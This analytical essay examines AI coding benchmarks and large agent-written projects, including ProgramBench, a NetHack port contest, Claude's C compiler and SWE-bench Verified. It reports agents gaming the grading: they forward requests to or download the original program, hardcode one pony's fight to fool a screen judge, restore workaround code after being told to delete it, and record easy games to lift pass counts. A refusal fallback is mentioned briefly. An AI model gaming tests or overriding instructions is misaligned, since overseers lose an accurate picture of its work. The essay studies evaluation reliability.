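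Epoch AI's public leaderboard uses a harder version of the benchmark, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the launch. It leaves out the smallest programs and keeps 15. Models rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and make three attempts at each. The budget is also larger, at 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. A model's score is its average rate of perfect rebuilds, so a single lucky run raises it less than if only the best attempt counted.

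A ProgramBench score for Claude Fable 5 could also be misleading. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts or handed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its chart gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. A low score under Fable 5's name might therefore reflect its safeguards more than its programming ability.

### Why the results differ so much

Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the programs in ProgramBench but failed only one test on MirrorCode's gotree, so the difference in results can't just be because MirrorCode tested better models. Program size doesn't fully explain it either. Gotree is almost twice as long as the median ProgramBench program, which has 8,635 lines, and none of the nine models solved even the much smaller programs in ProgramBench, one of which has only 212 lines.

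Part of the explanation is that it is hard to pass every test without seeing any. If a rebuild had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would have a 46% chance of passing all 770 tests in a typical ProgramBench task. At 99% per test, the chance would be about 1 in 2,300. The true odds are better, because one bug can cause many failures and so real results aren't independent, but a rebuild that is very close to the original can still be unlikely to pass every test.

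MirrorCode also requires a perfect score, but its agents can see and fix most of their mistakes. If a visible test fails because a date is in the wrong format, correcting the format will probably make some hidden tests pass too. On ProgramBench, an agent has to find the same mistake by guessing which input to try on both the original program and its own.

The budgets also look important, although agents rarely reached the limits on ProgramBench. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, a tiny fraction of what it spent on gotree. In 98.1% of ProgramBench runs, the agent stopped because it decided it had finished, so more time would not have helped in those runs. GPT-5.4 typically used only 17 commands, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Visible tests may have helped on MirrorCode partly by showing agents that they hadn't finished.

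MirrorCode also chose more suitable programs. For its preliminary version, it vetted four by hand, looking for programs that a human engineer could plausibly rebuild under similar conditions and whose documentation came close to a full specification. ProgramBench deliberately skipped this vetting. It treats the original program as the complete specification and any consistent behaviour as fair to test. Because its test-writing agent was trying to reach every line of code, some of the tests probably cover behaviour that few users ever see.

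A commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post about the benchmark, objected to counting only perfect scores. The commenter argued that any benchmark looks harder if every answer in a set must be right, and that the full spread of pass rates would be more useful. The spread would distinguish a rebuild with one mistake from one with hundreds, but it would not show how serious the mistakes are. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed is not a reliable guide to how much of the program works.

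### Good programs that fail

Strictly speaking, Opus 4.7 didn't solve gotree. Its best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing an unusual case in a little-used command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes, but it says the model solved this one and explains in a footnote that it considers the rebuild near-perfect. "Near-perfect" seems a reasonable description. Rejecting the program would be a false rejection for a biologist who never edits date annotations, though one who does might run into a real fault.

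In the gotree case the rebuild was probably at fault, but a rebuild can also fail by being better than the original. Most programs have bugs, and an exact copy must reproduce them. For example, many programming languages give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because of how computers store fractions. If a calculator program prints that number, a rebuild that prints 0.3 would fail a test of exact output, even though it would suit nearly everyone better. Copying a bug can also make the code worse, since a programmer may have to add special cases to a tidy design to produce the same wrong value.

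Yang and colleagues considered separating meaningful behaviour from accidents like these but concluded that the choice was too subjective. They point out that the eighth decimal place doesn't matter to most people but might to someone calculating a satellite's path. They found five programs where such details could have affected the tests, including a calculator and a tool that simulates molecules, but saw no tests in those five that depended on the details.

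The most heated dispute is over whether the tests require behaviour that the agent has no reasonable way to discover. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* examines the task for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests use two commands, given as "hrum" and "kfreq", that aren't in the documentation the agent receives, and the agent that wrote the tests knew these commands were undocumented. Yang and colleagues, however, report that they audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands.

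These claims conflict. A specific example that anyone can check is stronger evidence than a general statement that an audit found nothing, so the audit probably missed at least this case. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, and it doesn't support the title's suggestion that the whole benchmark is impossible. But a task counts as solved only if every test passes, so even one unfair command can make a good rebuild of seqtk fail.

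Yang and colleagues' main defence is that the agent can discover anything the tests check by running the same command in the original program. In principle this is true even of "kfreq". There are about 12 million possible five-letter names, and a script that tried 1,000 a second would get through them in a little over three hours, within the time limit. But an agent that did this would show only that it suspected a hidden command and was willing to try every name. Yang and colleagues themselves say that tests of undiscoverable features would encourage this sort of blind search. A model that remembered seqtk's source code could simply type "kfreq", so a test like this can favour memory over honest investigation.

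Another commenter on the post noticed that many tests were labelled as ones the original program had failed, including 79 in one task, about 10% of its total. The commenter took this as a sign that the tests were unsound, but the benchmark ignores these tests, as Yang and colleagues said it would. The labels do show that the agent writing the tests often got the original's behaviour wrong, which is a good reason to check the remaining tests by hand.

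Vetto, a company that builds tasks of this kind, audited ProgramBench and then made a new set of 50 tasks, *ProgramBench Vetted*. It aimed to fix unfair tests, duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to cheat. Duplicate tests credit an agent repeatedly for the same behaviour, so a rebuild that reproduced only a shallow part of the program could earn a high partial score.

Five leading models write the tests for each program in up to 15 attempts. Vetto's pipeline then removes tests that the original program fails, that a dummy program passes or that duplicate other tests. AI "judges" inspect the result, and AI "doctors" repair any faults the judges find and send it back for another inspection. Other agents try to cheat. A person reviews the task if repeated repairs fail, and people make the final decision to accept it. The judges examine the tests alongside the material that the agent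 will receive, so they are well placed to notice a command that appears in only one of the two.

This process is more thorough than a single audit at the end. It still relies heavily on AI models to decide what is fair, and the account of how well it works comes from the company that built it. Vetto also kept the rule that a rebuild must pass every test to count as solved, so a good rebuild could still fail because of the remaining errors in the tests.

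### Finding or remembering the original

The easiest way to match a program perfectly is to submit the program itself. In early trials, Yang and colleagues saw agents do nearly that by submitting a few lines of code that forwarded every request to the original. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project it was rebuilding, most likely from the help text, and downloaded its source code from GitHub. Either submission could pass all the tests without showing any ability to build software.

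Both teams took precautions against this. Before scoring, ProgramBench deletes any file identical to the original. MirrorCode copies the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded on the current version of MirrorCode.

At first, Yang and colleagues gave four models full internet access but told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges then read the commands from each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had cheated.

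| Model with internet access | Tasks where most judges found cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |

For the three models with high rates, 79% to 95% of the flagged runs involved looking up source code. Agents copied the code from GitHub, installed the program through a package manager or read files that an installer had left on the computer.

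It was often hard to say what counted as cheating. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of other software that handlr depends on. Five judges called this cheating and four called it legitimate, because the agent hadn't read handlr's own code. For the same three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, but even a much lower rate of cheating would have made the scores hard to trust. Yang and colleagues blocked the internet altogether.

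That hasn't stopped all the cheating. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs another software benchmark, says the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the test even with the internet blocked while they worked. On its own benchmark, Snorkel AI found that agents that recognised they were taking a test tended to start looking for ready-made solutions.

An agent may also have memorized the original during training, since both benchmarks use open-source programs and developers train language models on large amounts of public code. Without internet access, it could still recall how a program works and write it out again, which would be copying even if the agent followed every rule.

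To test for memorisation, Yang and colleagues made the models use a different programming language from the original's. If the models were reproducing memorised code, their scores should have fallen. Scores did fall for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the rest hardly changed. A steady score doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that has memorised a program in Rust might be able to translate it into Python. A lower score might mean only that the model writes better code in the original language. At most, the experiment shows that the models' scores didn't generally depend on reproducing the original code word for word.

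The finished programs are better evidence of whether models recited the originals from memory. Even the rebuilds that passed at least 75% of the tests had fewer files and functions than the originals, and when models could choose a language, they used the original's only half the time. A recited program would look more like its source. But this comparison wouldn't reveal whether a model had remembered the general method or a few hidden features, such as seqtk's commands.

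Epoch AI instead screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them. The successes are stronger evidence for this than the failures, because they show that models can rebuild a program without having memorised it, provided the screen works well. The failures show only that memorisation wasn't enough for those programs, which might have been among the hardest.

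The developers keep three of the 25 programs private. This prevents anyone from training a model on those tests, but it doesn't help if the programs' code is already in the training data. Asking for a rebuild in Ada makes word-for-word recall less likely, though a model could still translate what it remembers.

Vetto suggests that having read a program's code may not help a model reconstruct that code from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't say what B is. The comparison would be more convincing if the agents didn't know what they were rebuilding. Claude Opus 4.5 identified a project from the running program alone, and once an agent has the name, it can try to recall the code from that instead of working back from the behaviour.

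### What the tests don't measure

A rebuilt program can pass every test and still be too slow to use. Yang and colleagues say that ProgramBench doesn't measure speed, memory use or disk space, and that a passing program could be orders of magnitude slower than the original. This is a serious gap for programs such as zstd, a compression tool that people choose largely because it is fast. Nearly all the originals are written in Rust, Go, C or C++, but the models chose Python, which is usually much slower, in 36% of their runs.

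The benchmark also doesn't score how well the agent organised the code, which affects how easily someone could change it later. Yang and colleagues compared the structure of the rebuilds that passed at least 75% of their tests with that of the originals. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines and three files, against 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Four models they examined more closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the original programmers, and their functions were longer on average. Models often put nearly all their code in one place. GPT-5.4 typically wrote at least 96% of its final code in a single step.

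These figures are easy to overinterpret. A rebuild that fails up to a quarter of its tests may be short partly because it does less. The original may also contain code that has built up over years and that a new version doesn't need. But a few long functions in a single file are often hard for other programmers to work with. An evaluator could check whether that was true here by asking people or agents to add the same feature to both versions and comparing how long it took. Marking the rebuild down for having fewer files than the original would repeat the mistake of the grader who preferred the broken palindrome checker because it looked right.

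### When an exact match is the job

Sometimes a person does need a copy that behaves exactly like the original, bugs included. A company might want to replace an old program that hundreds of its other programs rely on. If one of them searches the old program's error messages for a certain phrase, a clearer message would break it. If another corrects for a known rounding error, fixing the error would make its results wrong. Testing for exact output makes sense in this case. But passing is good evidence only for the kinds of input the tests cover, and the replacement would also have to be fast enough.

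A program's output may need to match the original exactly for some tasks but not for others. When FFmpeg copies a sound file without converting it, the copy should be identical, and one of ProgramBench's tests checks that every byte is the same. Two compression tools, however, can shrink a file in different ways and both be correct, as long as the user gets the original file back. ProgramBench's published test for zstd doesn't require a rebuild to produce the same compressed file as the original. It compresses some random data, has the program confirm that the compressed file is sound, then damages one byte and checks that the program detects the damage.

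*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes finding out which differences matter by running software that depends on the program and checking whether it still works. Anthropic did something similar when it used a C compiler written by Claude to build the Linux kernel. This method would ignore a harmless change in wording and catch one that broke another program, provided the dependent software used enough of the original's features. The post also suggests giving more weight to tests of important features, although someone would have to decide which features are important.

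A commenter on the post proposed a much stricter test, in which a second AI model reads the code of both programs and searches for an input that makes them behave differently. The rebuild passes if the second model can't find one. That model is close to the best possible judge in the definition of distinguishability, because it looks for differences where they are most likely to be. The test would suit the company replacing its old program, which needs to know about every difference. It would be too strict for someone who only wants a working calculator, because it would fail the version that prints 0.3.

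## Two large rewrites: a NetHack port and a C compiler

ProgramBench and MirrorCode hide the original program's code from the agent, but *The Teleport Contest* (Bau, 2026) lets agents read all of the original code. The contest invited anyone to port NetHack, a 46-year-old dungeon game, by rewriting it in JavaScript. Version 5.0 of the game has 442,901 lines of code. The port has to be readable, run in a web browser and reproduce the original exactly, including its bugs.

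### How the contest scores a port

NetHack draws its dungeon with text characters on a screen 80 characters wide and 24 high. The contest uses 88 recorded games, each with a fixed list of keystrokes. A judging program feeds them to the port and awards a point each time its screen matches the original's. The contest's website, *The Teleport Coding Challenge*, lists a maximum score of 22,670 points. Contestants can practise on 44 of the games, and the organisers keep the other 44 secret as a held-out test.

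NetHack uses random numbers to decide fights and much else, so two games with the same keystrokes would normally turn out differently. Each recording also fixes the seed, a starting value from which the program calculates its sequence of "random" numbers. The port must draw from that sequence at the same moments as the original. If it skips a single dice roll, every later roll uses the wrong number, and the two games soon differ. The judge reports whether the draws match but scores only the screens.

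### The pony and the zombie

In July, *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) compared the code of two entries written by AI agents, Xeophon and Lockwo. Florian Brand ran the agent that wrote Xeophon using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Owen Lockwood built Lockwo.

In one of the public games, a knight has just climbed off a pet pony. After the 41st keystroke, the screen shows a message that the pony has bitten a kobold zombie. After the 42nd, it shows a message that the zombie is destroyed. The letter Z disappears from the map, and the pony, shown as the letter u, moves into the empty square. Both entries draw both screens perfectly.

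In the original game, the result depends on hit points, which measure how much more damage a creature can take. The zombie has 2. A dice roll determines whether the pony's bite does 1 or 2 points of damage, and here it does 2. The game subtracts the damage, which leaves the zombie with 0 hit points, and removes it. The game then raises the pony's maximum hit points from 7 to 8 for the kill.

Lockwo does the same calculation with a general rule for any attacker and defender. It prints the death message only if the defender's hit points have fallen below 1, and chooses between "killed" and "destroyed" according to whether the defender was a living creature.

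Xeophon first checks whether the attacker is a saddled pony. If so, it runs a sequence written for that pony's second attack. It rolls for damage and ignores the result, prints the message that the zombie is destroyed, rolls for the pony's reward and ignores that too, then deletes the zombie. "The dice are rolled for their count, not their consequences," Bau writes. The unused rolls keep the sequence of random numbers in step with the original.

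After the 42nd keystroke, the original game has a pony with 7 of 8 hit points and a zombie that died when it fell to 0 of 2. Lockwo has the same values. In Xeophon, the pony has 7 of 7 hit points, and the zombie disappeared while it still had 2 of 2.

If the damage roll had been 1, the original zombie would have survived with 1 hit point, but Xeophon's would still have vanished and the screens would have stopped matching. The mistake with the pony could stay hidden longer. Both ponies have 7 hit points at this stage, so the difference matters only once the original has healed to 8. An injury of 7 points would then kill Xeophon's pony, which can't get above 7, but not the original.

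Xeophon's code clearly exploits the judge. The contest's software checks only the screen and the number of dice rolls, and the code gets both right without simulating the fight that should produce them. A programmer who read it would reject it at once, but Xeophon's agent had written about 130,000 lines of surviving code in five weeks, too many for anyone to review carefully.

### Public and secret scores

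On 14 July, Xeophon ranked first among the entries written mostly by AI, and Lockwo ranked fourth. Xeophon had a nearly perfect score on the public games but a far lower one on the secret games. Lockwo had many fewer points in total, but its two scores were much closer together. Code written for one particular pony would produce a gap like Xeophon's, since it earns points in the game it was written for and few anywhere else.

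The contest adds the public and secret scores together, so half of the points come from games the agents could practise on. The secret score alone would better indicate how a port handles a new game, although ranking by it wouldn't necessarily put Lockwo ahead.

Keeping a test game secret stops an agent from preparing for it, but the judge can still miss a serious mistake because it looks only at the screen. In one secret game, Xeophon put a monster called a grid bug three squares from where it should have been. The mistake didn't show because the monster stayed in the dark for 60 keystrokes. Lockwo had the monster in the right square throughout.

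### Comparing hidden state

Lockwood dealt with this by making more of the game visible to the agent. He changed the original program so it recorded facts about every monster after each keystroke, including its position, hit points, how tame it was and whether it was afraid. The JavaScript port recorded the same facts. A third program compared the two records, stopped at the first difference and reported the keystroke, the monster, the two values and the nearby part of the original code.

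In the pony's fight, this tool would have stopped Xeophon at the 42nd keystroke, because the zombie disappeared with 2 hit points when it should have had 0. By reporting the wrong hit-point total, it would also have directed the agent to the damage code. An agent that sees only a wrong screen can change what is displayed without fixing the fight.

It's hard to say how much of Lockwood's better showing on unseen games came from this tool, because the two entries differed in many other ways. Lockwood also gave the agent its work one C function at a time, with the original code attached, and automatically rejected changes that broke something that had worked.

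Bau's own attempt at a port shows that agents can also get around a test that checks more than what appears on screen. His agents had already ported Rogue, an ancestor of NetHack, in 85 minutes. He then had them port an earlier version of NetHack, matching every random-number draw as well as every screen. Dozens of games soon matched, but about 18 kept failing for three weeks while the agents made around a hundred changes a day.

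The cause was an ordinary bug in the JavaScript version, which didn't wait properly for the player to press a key. But the agents decided the recordings were misleading. They wrote code that moved events from one step of the game to another until the two versions lined up, and invented a term, "sparse boundary frames", to explain why this was necessary. When Bau told them to delete the code, many tests that had been passing began to fail. Those passes had been false acceptances, but the agents treated losing them as damage and put the code back.

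Later, with three games still failing, the agents spent their time recording new games that were easy to pass. This raised the number of passing tests without fixing the three hard games. Bau eventually threw away more than 200,000 lines of code and started again.

Lockwood's tool has limits too. It compares only the facts he chose to record. If he had recorded the monsters' positions but not their hit points, it would have found nothing wrong with Xeophon's zombie. It also checks only situations that come up in the recorded games, so it doesn't test a spell that nobody casts in them.

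Comparing hidden state can also fail a good program. Suppose a programmer stored the damage each monster had taken instead of the hit points it had left. The game would play identically, but it would fail the comparison unless the programmer converted one number into the other. This is a small nuisance in a port, which is supposed to follow the original closely, but it would be a bigger problem for a program that did the same job by a different method.

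The tool also can't measure whether people could work with the code. A contestant known as serteal got a near-perfect score by using Emscripten, an existing compiler, to convert the C code to JavaScript automatically. The result simulates the C program's memory, so its hidden state should match almost perfectly. But *The Teleport Coding Challenge* says it is not yet the readable JavaScript port that the contest asked for.

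The contest's second phase is meant to test this. The organisers choose a slightly changed version of NetHack, and the ten best teams update their ports to match it. The organisers then divide each port's score by a penalty that grows with the amount of code the team changed. A port with one general rule for combat might need a single edit, while a port with separate code for each monster might need dozens. Under Bau's timetable, the first phase ends on 29 November 2026 and the second on 31 December, so there is no final result yet.

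### Claude's C compiler

Nobody builds other software on top of NetHack, so whoever judges the port has to inspect the game itself. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run, so evaluators can also test it by checking whether the translated programs work.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a test of this kind from February 2026. Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Each agent started a new task whenever it finished one. Agents claimed tasks by adding a small text file to the project, so that two of them wouldn't do the same work. No agent was in charge of the others.

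The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It can also compile the database programs SQLite, Postgres and Redis, as well as FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard C compiler test suites.

The real programs were the harder test. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large collections of small, separate tests but couldn't compile any large real program. A program like Linux uses the same features together, many times over, and a single mistake in compiling it can stop it from working.

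That also makes the cause of a failure hard to find. When the agents began work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

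If Claude's compiler mishandles one file out of 1,000, an agent can find that file in about ten attempts by halving the number of possible files each time. The files were chosen at random, so different agents could also find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those took a further search for pairs.

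The agents used GCC to locate mistakes, as Lockwood's tool used the original game. But Claude's compiler didn't have to produce the same instructions as GCC, since two compilers can translate a line of C differently and both be right. The compilers only had to agree on how code in one file works with code in another, such as how functions pass values to each other, because otherwise a kernel built partly with each would crash.

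### What the compiler can't do

On the common x86 processors, Linux starts up with a short piece of 16-bit code that must fit within 32 kilobytes. The version Claude's compiler produced took up more than 60, so the compiler hands this step to GCC, which Carlini openly calls cheating. Some ProgramBench agents did something similar on a larger scale, passing every request on to the original program. On the other two processor families, Claude's compiler does the whole translation itself.

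The agents also wrote an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. These still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The compiler can't build every project, and the programs it does build run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini judged the Rust code reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features. Carlini tried to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

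Newer models would probably get further. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu gave agents the published specification of the Zstd compression format and asked them to write a program from it without seeing the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its medium setting, passed every test in about 63% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in more than 99%, for about $1 an attempt. Larger programs were still difficult. When agents worked on Pandoc, which converts documents between formats, none of the testing methods led to a perfect score, even after an average of about 14 rounds of work.

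### Testing a program through other software

As with rebuilt programs, testing a compiler through other software ignores harmless differences. But some faults don't break anything during the test.

Slow code is one example, since a kernel can start correctly and still run slowly. Wrong code can also go unnoticed. On Hacker News, an engineer who had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Linux to build with another compiler, Clang, listed three milestones: the kernel builds, it starts, and the compiler's translation is correct. They said the last was still uncertain even for the compilers that professionals use. Starting a kernel runs only part of its code, so a mistake in a printer driver would stay hidden until somebody plugged in a printer.

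Compiling working software is also a poor test of how a compiler handles mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler handled rare features of C well, including arithmetic on complex numbers, but gave no warning about many invalid programs, such as ones that define two things with the same name in the same place.

The Shape of Code attributes this to the training data, which consists largely of code that compiles and so contains few such errors. Carlini's testing method seems at least as good an explanation. Linux and SQLite also contain almost none of these errors, so a compiler that never checks for them can still build both. Testing whether the compiler catches them would require deliberately broken programs that it has to reject.

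Carlini's list of successes also includes real programs that the agents had practised on, so these were not held-out tests. Once the compiler was passing 99% of the standard tests, each agent worked on compiling a different program, such as SQLite or Redis, and they then worked on Linux. Xeophon's score on the public games had a similar problem. The practice is less of a worry here, because an agent can't get through a whole kernel by writing special code for each line, as Xeophon's could for one pony. But the agents could fix only the bugs that these programs exposed. Carlini invited readers to try the compiler on their own projects, which is a better test of how it handles unfamiliar code.

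### Did Claude remember other compilers?

Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the programmers have never seen the source code of the product they are recreating. Critics objected that Claude had almost certainly seen the source code of GCC and several other C compilers, since it is public.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is a generally favourable review of the agents' code by the creator of LLVM, the set of compiler components on which Clang runs. Lattner agrees about the training data, concluding that both LLVM and GCC were clearly in it and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. But he rejects the complaint that the compiler drew on earlier work, noting that he learned from GCC himself when building Clang.

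Other defenders of the project reply that Claude can't have copied the compiler word for word, because no such compiler in Rust existed online. That doesn't rule out the kind of translation Lattner describes.

The failures of earlier models are a better reply. GCC and LLVM have been public for decades, so their code was very probably in Claude Opus 4.5's training data too. That evidently wasn't enough, because Opus 4.5 couldn't produce a compiler that handled large programs. Opus 4.6 may have memorized more of that code, but it also had to make the parts work together in a new language and find out why Linux wouldn't start.

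The missing error checks are also evidence against the compiler being a straight translation. GCC and Clang contain a lot of code to catch invalid programs, and a faithful copy of either would have included it. However much of them Claude remembered, the agents produced the parts they needed to compile working programs.

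## Bug fixes graded by tests written for the human fix

Fixing a bug in a program that people already use is a more ordinary job for a programmer than porting a 46-year-old game or writing a C compiler. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a language model can fix such bugs, using ones that programmers have already fixed.

### How SWE-bench turns a fix into a problem

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the bugs in *SWE-bench* from 12 popular open-source Python projects. On GitHub, where these projects keep their code, a user reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an *issue*. A programmer with a solution submits it as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests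 with and without the rest of the pull request, and kept a problem only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. This left 2,294 problems.

A model receives the text of the issue and the program's code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests that failed before the human fix must now pass, which should show that the bug is gone. Tests that passed both before and after the human fix must still pass, which should show that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

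The programmer's fix is called the *gold patch*. Nobody compares the model's patch with it, and Jimenez and colleagues note that a model can solve the problem another way. But the tests come from the same pull request as the gold patch, and whoever wrote them usually knew what the fix looked like. If a test checks a detail specific to that fix, the model's patch has to reproduce it to pass.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives examples of a fair test and an unfair one. A user of SymPy, an algebra package, reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer, so any working fix should pass. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, reported that a function ignored an option called "copy". A programmer reading this might reasonably make the option work, but the maintainers decided to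 phase it out. The test passes only if the program shows a particular two-sentence warning, including the number of the version that will drop the option. The maintainers agreed on the wording in a discussion the model can't read.

### Screening out unfair tests

OpenAI recruited 93 developers to check 1,699 of the problems, with three developers checking each. The developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject a valid fix and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded every problem in which at least one of the three saw a serious flaw, 68.3% in all. These figures probably overstate how many problems were unfair, as OpenAI acknowledged, because one cautious reviewer was enough to remove a problem. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 of the remaining problems and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

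GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty. GPT-4o had therefore probably been failing many of the discarded problems for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### What OpenAI found when it looked again

SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of progress in AI programming, but by early 2026 scores had nearly stopped rising. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures.

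OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI reports that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the human fix that the description didn't mention, which OpenAI calls *narrow tests*. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't ask for, which it calls *wide tests*. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

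One example of a narrow test involves pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user asked for its diagrams to include type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file loads that function by name. The user's report doesn't mention the name, and a patch can draw the diagram correctly without using it. But any patch that uses a different name fails, because the test file crashes before it tests anything.

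The example of wide tests comes from SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function missed 0 when it was a correct answer. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p isn't prime. The benchmark gives the model only the report about the missing 0 but uses the tests for all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported fault but failed the tests for the others.

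About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. If all the others were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. A model could score somewhat higher, since OpenAI describes some of the flawed problems as extremely difficult rather than impossible. But a model that scored much higher would have to be passing tests by some means other than reading the issue and fixing the bug.

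### Remembering the human fix

An unfair test is much less of an obstacle to a model that has seen the gold patch. In one problem from Django, a package for building websites, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. Someone who had read only the issue would have to invent a name, and could just as well choose "no_create". In its reasoning on this problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1.

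GPT-5.2 wrote the code instead of reciting a whole fix, but its memory supplied the one thing a good programmer couldn't have worked out from the issue. The undocumented commands in ProgramBench's seqtk task could similarly favour a model with a good memory.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. They account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. The model may not have memorized all 31 answers, since a model can sometimes guess a name from the way a project names other things. But even a few points from memorized answers could determine which of two leading models scores higher.

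To find out how much models remembered, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the gold patches and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three of the questioned models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes.

The published examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged, which is hard to explain except by memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy package Astropy word for word. But the human fix only deletes that comment and the code beneath it, so Opus could have learned both from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

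GPT-5.2 recalled two lines that make Django stop a login early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch (the human-written fix), but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. The gold patch first checks whether the username has arrived under another name, such as "email", and stops the login only if the username or password is still missing. GPT-5.2's version stops the login before checking, so it could refuse valid logins on a site where people sign in with an email address.

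In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for signs of memorization by comparing scores on issues from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models and thought it unlikely that models were "cheating" by reproducing newer versions of the code. But the best model in that comparison solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so there were few successes that memorization could have explained.

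OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

A patch can also pass the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one Django problem, the fix has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches that skip the conversion pass it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a language model to write extra tests for gaps like this. These tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since tests written by a model can also be too strict.

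Extra tests can't reveal everything that matters to the people who maintain a program. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any.

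The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the automated test scores and the lower merge rates from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

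Only part of this gap comes from bugs that the tests missed. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and those are false acceptances by any standard. They rejected others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Whether the tests should have failed such a patch depends on what the patch is for. A user who wants the bug gone could use it as it is, but a maintainer who has to look after the code for years might not want it.

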